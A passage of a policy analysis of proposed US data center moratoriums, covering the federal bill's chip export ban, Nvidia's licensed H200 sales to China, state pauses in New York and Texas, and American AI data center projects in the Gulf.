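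Demand for chips is strong enough that a domestic freeze alone would probably send a large share of them abroad. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies predicted that a new export rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The rule closes off some of Nvidia's foreign customers, whereas a freeze would close off its largest market, so some chips might take a while to sell.

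Section 4 is meant to prevent this. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. The ban also covers "reexport", meaning shipment from one foreign country to another. This matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so a chip can reach a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. American companies would face the same ban as foreign ones, so Microsoft could not send chips to its own sites in a country without comparable laws.

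Allies would have great difficulty meeting the bill's export requirements. A country would need government approval of AI products before release and some equivalent of the American conditions on jobs, shared wealth, subsidies, community consent and union labor. No ally seems to have all of these. Even the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, the most likely alternatives in the Carnegie model, would probably have to pass new laws before they could receive American chips.

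Companies would then have few places to send the freed chips. They could send some to small American data centers that the definition does not cover and store others until the moratorium ended. Chipmakers would soon cut their orders from TSMC. Compute would grow more slowly in most of the world, and companies whose American projects were blocked would have little reason to move them abroad, since they could not export the chips.

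The strength of the ban would depend on the Secretary of Commerce, because the bill does not say what makes another country's laws comparable. A secretary who wanted to promote exports could accept a country's laws with little justification. The bill also defines "AI data center" only for Section 3, although Section 4 uses the same term.

As written, the export ban would also outlast the moratorium. The laws that ended the moratorium would lift only the restriction on American construction, while countries without comparable laws would remain cut off. Sanders's office presents the export ban as the bill's way of stopping a global race, and a permanent condition on chip sales would give other governments a reason to adopt safety rules. Purser accepts that American control over advanced chips could support international coordination on safety, but she doesn't want the United States to use that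 influence for "a hodgepodge of American labor and environmental priorities". Requiring only the review of AI products would place fewer demands on allies and serve the safety purpose just as well.

### Nvidia's licensed sales to China

China has no laws that the bill would count as comparable, so Section 4 would also end a trade that Washington recently allowed. American rules have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, formally stopped presuming that it would deny a license and began judging each application separately (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). The more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remained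 off limits.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions on these sales. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States for independent testing, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff. It could sell China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and the sales could not reduce the supply available to those customers. Lawfare, a national security law publication, reported that even this cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

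Far fewer chips have arrived. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese companies obtained about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Kress told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt did not change American licensing policy, so sales could resume if both Nvidia and Beijing wanted them to.

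The cap on Nvidia's chip sales to China depends on its sales to American customers for use in the United States. If a domestic freeze stopped those sales, the cap would stop growing. The licensing rule would therefore limit this one route even without Section 4, although the administration could rewrite the rule at any time.

Supporters of a moratorium can point to these sales when they answer the administration. The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that in November 2026 Trump urged the Senate to pass an energy bill and warned that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want". But his government had offered China data center chips, which are scarcer there than the buildings to house them.

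An H200 has roughly the same raw computing power as an H100. If China received 900,000 H200s, its stock would rise from 2 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and the American advantage in compute would fall from 7.2:1 to about 5:1 (14.4 million / 2.9 million). For cuts to American compute to reduce the ratio as much, the United States would have to lose about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is almost a third of its stock and five times the number of chips sold to China.

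The administration has a defense of its chip sales. Officials concluded that selling China an older chip could slow its effort to make its own without giving up the American lead in performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This is coherent if Chinese dependence on American suppliers is worth more than the compute China gains. But someone who believes that has accepted a large loss in the compute ratio for another goal, so they can't object to a moratorium merely because it would also reduce the ratio. The charge of inconsistency is much weaker against people who want to build at home and also block sales to China. It also doesn't refute the race objection, which could be sound even if the government making it doesn't act on it.

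### How much China can make for itself

No American law can forbid Huawei to sell chips in China. Since the first export controls in 2022, Chinese companies have worked harder on their own designs. Tom's Hardware describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as slower than Nvidia's chips but increasingly serviceable, and reports that the factories making it are producing a larger share of usable chips. Purser thinks sustained controls can speed up such efforts in the long run.

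The quantities are small for now. If 900,000 chips are twice China's expected output in 2026, that output is about 450,000 H200-equivalents, which is consistent with Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's production. The table starts with the same national stocks as before, holds the American stock constant for a year and varies how much China adds.

| What China adds during the frozen year | H100-equivalents added | American lead in compute afterwards |
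|---|---|---|
| Its own production | 450,000 | 5.9 to 1 |
| Its own production and the H200s held in Hong Kong | 1.05 million | 4.7 to 1 |
| Its own production and the full H200 allowance | 1.35 million | 4.3 to 1 |
| Growth at the official Chinese rate of 146 percent | 2.9 million | 2.9 to 1 |

China's own factories would supply less than a sixth of the chips needed for the official growth rate. That rate may partly measure other kinds of computing, and the rest of the growth would have to come from foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or already have on order. Either way, a freeze shrinks the US lead much less if China can add only the chips it makes.

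The protection would weaken as Chinese production grew. If output doubled every year from 450,000, the American lead would fall to 4.3 to 1 after a second frozen year and 2.8 to 1 after a third. Under a perfectly enforced export ban, the United States would therefore lose about as much of its compute lead in three frozen years as it would in one at the official Chinese growth rate. The production figure is a single estimate and the doubling is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that the effect of a freeze on the American lead depends heavily on the export ban.

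### Smuggled and rented chips

Enforcement would not be perfect. Smugglers have already brought American chips into China. Section 4 would reduce the number of new chips in third countries, from which smugglers often divert them, but it would also make each smuggled chip more valuable while idle stock piled up. It gives BIS no new staff or money. Even licensed sales are hard to police. Lawfare cites two CNAS researchers who found "significant verification challenges" in the H200 certifications, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China.

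A Chinese company can also avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover such rentals because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Leading Chinese laboratories gained access outside China to Blackwell chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell them, according to a TechCrunch report summarized in UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*.

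On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this practice. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Linked sites count together, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from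 this requirement if they report on their shipments.

Smaller rentals remain legal, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would help it serve users but would be a poor way to train one large model. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, but BIS then acted on its existing authority.

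Section 4 of the bill controls the movement of hardware but does not mention rental, so on its own it would leave Chinese companies free to rent American chips already abroad. The November rule covers many of those rentals but lets American companies keep moving data centers to other countries for other customers. With both in force, the United States would lose less of its lead from a freeze at home, but none of these measures would limit the chips that China makes.

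### The charge that America would neither build nor sell

NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* reports that members of both parties think a moratorium would disarm the United States in its race with China. Because Section 4 bans chip exports, these critics can also argue that American companies would be unable to build data centers at home or sell chips abroad, leaving both AI and the world chip market to China.

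Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, have made similar arguments about milder restrictions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world could push excluded countries toward open-source AI and a rival set of technology led by China. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Another CSIS paper, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, argues that a different export bill would block even chips that pose no threat to national security. Both criticisms apply more strongly to Section 4, because it would cut off close allies along with everyone else.

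In the first years, China could not take over the market that American companies left. Its factories make far too few chips to replace Nvidia's, and every chip that Huawei sold to Brazil or Malaysia would be one fewer for Chinese laboratories. Most foreign demand would go unmet. The critics have a better case over a longer period, because customers with no other supplier would pay high prices that could finance new Chinese factories. Since Section 4 has no end date, Chinese companies could plan on having those customers for many years. Beijing might also retaliate, as its Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures against the much narrower November rule.

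Denying chips to allies such as Canada or Japan does nothing to keep democracies ahead of China, but people who want every country to slow down see it as part of the ban's purpose. They still have reason to worry about how the allies react, since an international agreement would need those countries' support.

Masley's view is informative because he opposes most of the campaign against data centers. He thinks the backlash is neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety. He argues that companies turned away from one county go to another, and that restrictions mostly make AI slower and more expensive for the public while the most important training runs continue. But he names one outcome that would prove him wrong, a national moratorium with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He writes that this is "within the window of possibly good governance of AI", but adds that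 he doesn't know.

Masley's concession is narrower than support for the Sanders bill. He means controls on China, whereas Section 4 applies to every country without comparable laws, and he says nothing in favor of the bill's conditions on labor or subsidies. Still, he is one of the campaign's best-informed critics, and he regards export controls as essential. A supporter of the bill who accepts his reasoning should be unwilling to trade Section 4 away.

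### The bill after the midterm elections

The bill made little progress in its first months. On 24 June, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium. *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) described him as one of the highest-ranking lawmakers to do so. A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that his committee would soon vote on data center energy legislation that did not include a moratorium.

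Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. According to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026), there were also 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states, and voters chose some form of restriction or ban in all but one. In exit polling cited in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. People can object to a data center nearby without wanting a national ban, but in a separate ABC News poll, 66 percent opposed building any more data centers in the United States.

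On 17 November a group of House Democrats and members-elect urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree of Maine. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Pingree on energy costs, the strain on the grid and pollution. A few Democrats do make the safety argument. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote later that month that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

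Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for a moratorium six days before the House Democrats did. His post on 11 November listed "MORATORIUM on data centers" among five things for Senate Republicans to do before they lost their majority. He did not endorse the Sanders bill or mention exports. Townhall (2026), a conservative site that opposes the idea, noted that his reasons were unclear. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists senators who might join him, but most have supported only local or state moratoriums, or rules that make data centers pay for their own power.

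Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress opens in January 2027. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute told Edwards that a similar proposal was likely but that its support was unclear. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Reason predicted in March that Trump would veto the bill, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) finds that new Democratic members are not fully aligned on data centers, and it describes several proposals to tax data centers instead of imposing a moratorium. Senator Warner, who opposes the moratorium, has introduced one of those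 proposals.

Milder measures have a better chance of passing. The GRID Act, which Hawley wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make large new data centers supply their own power instead of connecting to the grid. Other bills would charge them for grid upgrades or end their tax breaks. These measures could make American compute more expensive, but they would not stop companies from building data centers, and they were not written to control chip exports.

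If a moratorium did advance, Congress could easily drop the export ban from it. The voters who strengthened support for a moratorium in November object to costs, noise and pollution near their homes, which the export ban wouldn't address. Chip companies and allied governments would lobby hard against the ban. Congress could then pass a moratorium that satisfied most of the campaign but still allowed the chips that American data centers would have used to be exported.

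## State pauses in New York and Texas

While the federal bill was in committee, New York and Texas stopped issuing some of the approvals that data centers need. If the blocked projects were soon built in other states, the pauses reduced US compute only slightly, and the first premise of the race objection does not hold for the pauses.

### What the two states stopped

Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's moratorium, the first in any state, on 14 July 2026. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) explains that her executive order pauses state environmental permits for data centers using at least 50 megawatts, for up to one year. During the pause, the state's environmental department is to work out what rules such sites need. Because the order works through permits, it should not stop a company that already has them. Earlier that year, Maine's legislature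 voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the measure because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

Texas accounts for much more of the country's planned data center capacity than New York. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts almost 100 gigawatts there, out of 331 gigawatts nationwide, according to Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted the industry, ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centers until regulators had audited the applicants. Each company had to disclose information including its owners, tax breaks, water use and power supply, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record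 peak demand, and about 90 percent of them came from data centers.

The August order left existing data centers alone. It also exempted sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, and sites with their own power supply, as Jacobs points out in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits to data center projects until the audit was complete. This largely closed the exemption for sites with their own power supply, because a site that burns gas for its own electricity still needs an air permit. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the directive had no fixed end date.

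The Texas pause on permits lasted eight weeks. Some construction permits got through an automated filing system in October, and the regulator then suspended 17 approvals and made applicants file on paper (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause after the vote. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November. The halt on grid connections was still in force in late November, and ERCOT aimed to publish its audit on 10 December.

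Hinojosa has promised a moratorium of her own on "any new permits", to last until the legislature passes protections for residents. She wants developers to use licensed union labor and to show that households won't pay more for power or water. She would also end subsidies and give communities a say over where data centers go. She takes office on 19 January 2027 and can replace Abbott's directives that day, but new laws would generally not take effect until 1 September. Even then, much of the industry's work could continue. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has 25 gigawatts of projects under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. A further 90 gigawatts exist only as announcements or grid studies.

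### Blocked, delayed and moved projects

Cities and counties have gone further than the states. After the November elections, Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* cited a tracker with 372 moratoriums and 43 permanent bans. The United States has more than 3,000 counties and many more towns, so most places remain open to data centers.

Many of the limits voters approved in November also allow some construction. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) finds that Midwestern measures typically set a 25-megawatt limit and that some last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Other measures are much stricter. Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, chose outright bans by about three to one, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than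 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

The best-known estimates of what opponents have stopped come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Foroohar (2026), in *Is AI the new fracking?*, gives its total for 2025 as $156 billion of projects stopped or stalled. Spotlight PA (2026) puts the value for the first three months of 2026 at roughly $130 billion, across at least 75 projects. These totals combine cancelled projects with late ones. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) separates them for an earlier period:

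| Period | Blocked | Delayed | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 6 projects | 10 projects | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | 8 projects | 9 projects | $98 billion |

More than half of the 33 projects were only delayed. One of them, a $17 billion development near Atlanta, went on hold when the county imposed a 180-day moratorium. A blocked project may also reappear at another site, and the totals don't separate out projects that moved. The dollar figures are therefore a poor measure of how much compute the country loses, though they are a good measure of the trouble local opposition causes developers.

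### How much of the pipeline is real

In August, the research firm BloombergNEF warned that Abbott's grid pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand, nearly 20 percent of the American development pipeline, according to POWER magazine's *Batch Zero*. The pipeline includes every project that developers have proposed, many of which are never built.

McEntush writes in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (2026) that developers routinely submit projects at several sites, often with no customer. McEntush writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with no obvious reason to play down the boom. Before the pause, ERCOT had adopted rules to filter out such applications by requiring a deposit, a contracted customer and rights to the land. When the utility Exelon introduced similar rules, its expected data center load fell by 40 percent in one quarter, according to Reason's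 *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026).

*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy forecasting firm Rystad Energy, forecasts that companies will complete only 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030. If Hinojosa's pause lasts until September 2027, the firm expects it to delay about 3 gigawatts. If Texas extends the pause for another year, it would delay more than 10 gigawatts, and the country would end 2029 with about 170 gigawatts of installed capacity instead of 177. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030.

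If Texas does not impose a new pause, Rystad Energy expects restrictions to delay about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity nationwide, less than 1 percent of its forecast. New York's moratorium and the hundreds of local ones therefore have little effect on the national total. Ordinary construction delays already push almost a third of the capacity expected in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

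### Narayanan's estimate of the delay to AI

According to Masley, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has estimated that a one-year ban in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley doesn't give the calculation, but we can reach a similar number from figures already mentioned.

Suppose the state has an average share of American construction, which is one-fiftieth, or 2 percent. Rystad Energy finds that 16 percent of the capacity it expects still needs approval. A ban on approvals would then remove 0.02 × 0.16, or 0.32 percent, of national capacity. The conversion from compute to time used for the national freeze also works here. If American developers lose a share *s* of their compute, the delay in years is:

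−ln(1 − *s*) / ln(*a*)

As before, *a* is the factor by which the compute needed for a given model falls each year, either 16 or 60 in MIRI's paper. With *s* = 0.0032, the delay is 10 hours if *a* is 16 and 7 hours if *a* is 60. Narayanan may have reasoned differently, but his figure doesn't require extreme assumptions.

The same formula gives much longer delays for Texas.

| Restriction | American capacity lost | Delay to frontier models |
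|---|---|---|
| One-year ban in an average state | 0.32% | 7 to 10 hours |
| New Texas pause until September 2027 | 1.7% (3 of 177 gigawatts) | 37 to 54 hours |
| Texas pause sustained for another year | 4% (7 of 177 gigawatts) | 4 to 5 days |
| Cancellation of everything BloombergNEF considers at risk | 20% | 20 to 29 days |

The last row is an upper bound because it counts every proposal as a real data center and every delay as a cancellation. The rows based on Rystad Energy's forecast are more realistic, but they too leave out any replacement capacity built in other states. They also include data centers that have nothing to do with AI. The formula could underestimate the effect of a ban that stopped the one site where a laboratory planned its largest training run, because spare capacity scattered over many smaller sites could not easily replace it.

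### Why projects stay in the country

A training data center needs power and empty land but doesn't have to be near its users, so a company has many places to choose from. When one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it, according to Masley. A developer that has already applied at several sites can move on to the next one.

State governments also compete with each other for data centers. While New York and Texas were pausing approvals, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania was offering faster permits and tax incentives to developers who met his standards, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Forkast quoted trade associations predicting that New York's moratorium would permanently divert investment to Virginia, Texas and Georgia. The associations have an interest in alarming New York's officials, but they did not name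 any foreign country.

Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* summarizes figures from the property company CBRE, which found that development was shifting from established centers such as northern Virginia to places with more land, including Louisiana and Texas. But CBRE also found that capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later, the first fall since 2020, as developers struggled with permits, zoning and power. CBRE must be counting far fewer projects than Modo Energy, which reports 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas alone, so the fall may not be nationwide.

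Moving would be harder for a company that had already secured several hundred megawatts at one site. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knew of no restriction that had blocked one. Most are far from residents who might object. The exception he gives is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. According to Brookings, the NAACP sued the company over fears of pollution from the site's turbines.

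Texas came closer than anywhere else to delaying a site of that size. The Stargate campus in Abilene was already running, so neither pause stopped it. But one of the first permits after the freeze went to a gas plant for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX plans at Starbase, on the Gulf coast. Mesa reports that the plant will have 35 turbines and produce about 750 megawatts, more than three times Abilene's computing capacity at the end of 2025. The freeze could have delayed that permit by at most eight weeks, and SpaceX had not yet built the data center.

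### What this means for the race objection

Opponents of New York's moratorium used the race objection immediately. R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* calls the moratorium "a broader setback for America" in the competition with China. But if the trade associations are right that the investment will go to Virginia, New York loses jobs and tax revenue while American compute stays about the same. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, also critical of such restrictions, calls a state's control over the technology "largely an illusion", since another state will build what the first one refuses. That criticism conflicts with the race objection, because a moratorium that only moves construction to another state doesn't give China the lead.

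Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who may chair a new House committee on AI, has warned that blocking construction locally would push data centers abroad, according to Mayer Brown. That could happen if most of the country closed to data centers, but a developer refused in one state can usually find another.

Even the longer Texas pause would cut American compute by only 4 percent, reducing the advantage over China from 7.2:1 to about 6.9:1. The delay would be four to five days, against an average American lead of about seven months. China would gain almost nothing, which is a defense against the race objection, but the pause would also do very little for safety because the world would get only a few more days to prepare for dangerous AI.

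### Whether local bans add up

Many supporters expect the local campaigns to lead to broader action. Ruddock (2025), in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*, presents them as an emergency brake on the industry and notes that more than 200 groups called for a national moratorium in December 2025. Local bans could lead to a national halt by closing off so many places that developers run out of sites, or by persuading Congress to act.

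Closing places one at a time has little effect at first because blocked projects can move elsewhere. The effect grows as the open places fill up, and it would be far larger if the five largest markets, Texas, Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Georgia, all stopped approvals together. From January, Democratic governors will lead states with 77 percent of announced capacity, including all five. If all those states refused approvals for a year and no project moved, the country would lose about 12 percent of its expected capacity, since only 16 percent still needs approval. The formula gives a delay of 12 to 17 days. A longer halt would cause a longer delay because companies would eventually finish the sites they had already started.

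Such a coordinated halt is unlikely. Most of the winning Democrats campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, according to Rystad Energy, and these rules are spreading faster than moratoriums. In Virginia, for example, companies that sign up for power from January will have to commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. These terms mainly deter speculative developers. The companies that train frontier models can afford them, and may benefit if fewer rivals compete for power.

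The political route is more plausible. When developers relocate, opposition can spread to the places they move to. Hill County, Texas, passed a one-year moratorium in May. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) quoted a commissioner's complaint that developers had "found a sweet spot in a state that has limited regulations". Three months later Texas had a statewide pause. Campaigns have also changed who holds office. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium, and six winning governors who supported moratoriums, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. Their outlet, More Perfect Union, campaigns against data centers, and 47 is less than a tenth of the seats in Congress. But few national politicians supported the idea a year earlier.

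However, the voters behind these victories mostly want things a government can provide without stopping AI. Hinojosa's moratorium would end once Texas had laws on bills, water and local consent, and since the election she has told CNN, "It is not that I hate data centers." If other states settle on similar terms, the campaign could achieve its aims and have no reason left to demand a national halt. Masley worries that a politician who supports a moratorium will get credit for being tough on AI, and that the next proposal, to regulate frontier models directly, will then seem unnecessary.

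Local bans are therefore a weak way to slow AI, though they have brought the once-marginal idea of a national moratorium into Congress. People who support local bans as a step toward a national moratorium can't answer the race objection by saying that a county or state ban is too small to help China. They have to justify the much larger loss of American compute that a national moratorium would cause.

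## Data centers in the Gulf states

If one American state refuses a data center, the developer can go to another, but a national moratorium would rule out building in any state. According to the relocation version of the race objection, the industry would then build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where the government controls land, power and a lot of money. American companies already have projects in both countries, so we can check what they have built, why they went there and what risks they took on.

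### Plans and working capacity

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, which is planned to hold up to five gigawatts of data centers on 26 square kilometers. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) says that people often confuse the campus with its first phase, Stargate UAE. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The other four gigawatts are still only planned. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the first phase will cost $30 billion and that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

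The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are due in 2026. They were almost finished in early October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, but The National wrote later that month that progress was unclear. Once open, they will give the site about as much computing capacity as OpenAI's Abilene campus had at the end of 2025. This would be a large increase for the Emirates, whose data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 megawatts.

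Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its main AI company, Humain, belongs to the state. The Public Investment Fund holds 51 percent and the oil company Saudi Aramco has held the rest since 1 November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW as it grows* (2026) reports that Humain aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027. But its campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, has 100 megawatts under construction, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October the company was still looking for a builder for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh. Together, the two sites would provide about 12 percent of the 2027 target even if both opened in time.

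| Project | Who controls it | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42, with American partners | 1 GW | First 200 MW almost finished |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | G42 | 4 GW | On paper |
| Neom campus, first phase | Humain and DataVolt, which will own the site | 360 MW | 100 MW under construction, opening from late 2027 |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | Humain | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender |
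| All Humain sites | Saudi state fund and Aramco | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Targets |

All these sites need American permission for their chips. Washington used to prohibit large sales to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). In 2025 Washington allowed the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 chips each. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that is enough for about 70 megawatts. In return for access to American technology, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters.

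The Emirates have since gained much freer access. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the country into a group of trusted partners that no other Arab state had joined. The Emirati government, G42 and approved American companies such as Amazon and xAI can now import AI chips without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Saudi Arabia did not receive this status. Humain plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips in stages from late 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department also approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of them for American-owned data centers and the rest for a Qatari state company.

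### What the war with Iran changed

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to Reuters. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack.

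Emirati officials then began to rethink the five-gigawatt campus. Several people briefed on the plans told Reuters that the government would probably spread the later phases across the country. It was also considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the campus would make it less attractive for training large models, because chips work best on a single training run when they are close together. Each additional site would also need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, as The National points out.

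The war did not stop data center construction in the Gulf. An executive at an Emirati state AI company told El Colombiano that work on Stargate UAE had never paused. At the end of August, Amazon still planned to open a cloud project in Saudi Arabia in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*). The war also helped the Emirates obtain chips, because the Commerce Department cited their help against Iran when it relaxed the export rules. Washington has therefore approved more chips for the region since the attacks than before them.

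Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how much the war could reduce the financial appeal of the Emirates. In their model, a 100-megawatt data center there had a lifetime value 3.5 percent higher than an American one before the war. For a short war, they assumed a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. For a long war, they doubled all three. The table compares the results with the effect of American delays, which the model puts at a 5.5 percent loss per year of delay.

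| Site | Lifetime value (American site without delay = 100) |
|---|---|
| Emirates, no war | 103.5 |
| United States, no delay | 100 |
| Emirates, short war | 98.3 |
| United States, one-year delay | 94.5 |
| Emirates, long war | 92.2 |
| United States, two-year delay | 89 |

On these figures, a one-year American halt would make the Emirates more attractive than the United States after a short war but not during a long one. A two-year halt would make the Emirates more attractive in either case. The researchers call the war estimates highly uncertain, and the model cannot assign a value to the possibility that a missile destroys the building. Still, the federal bill's halt has no end date, so investors who were free to take their chips abroad could reasonably expect a delay long enough to outweigh the war risk.

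### Whether American opposition sends projects abroad

The timing of the Gulf deals does not fit the claim that domestic opposition caused them. OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, five months before Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium and more than a year before New York adopted the first state moratorium. Some towns and counties had already rejected projects, but nearly all of the country was open to data centers, and OpenAI was building in Abilene at the same time.

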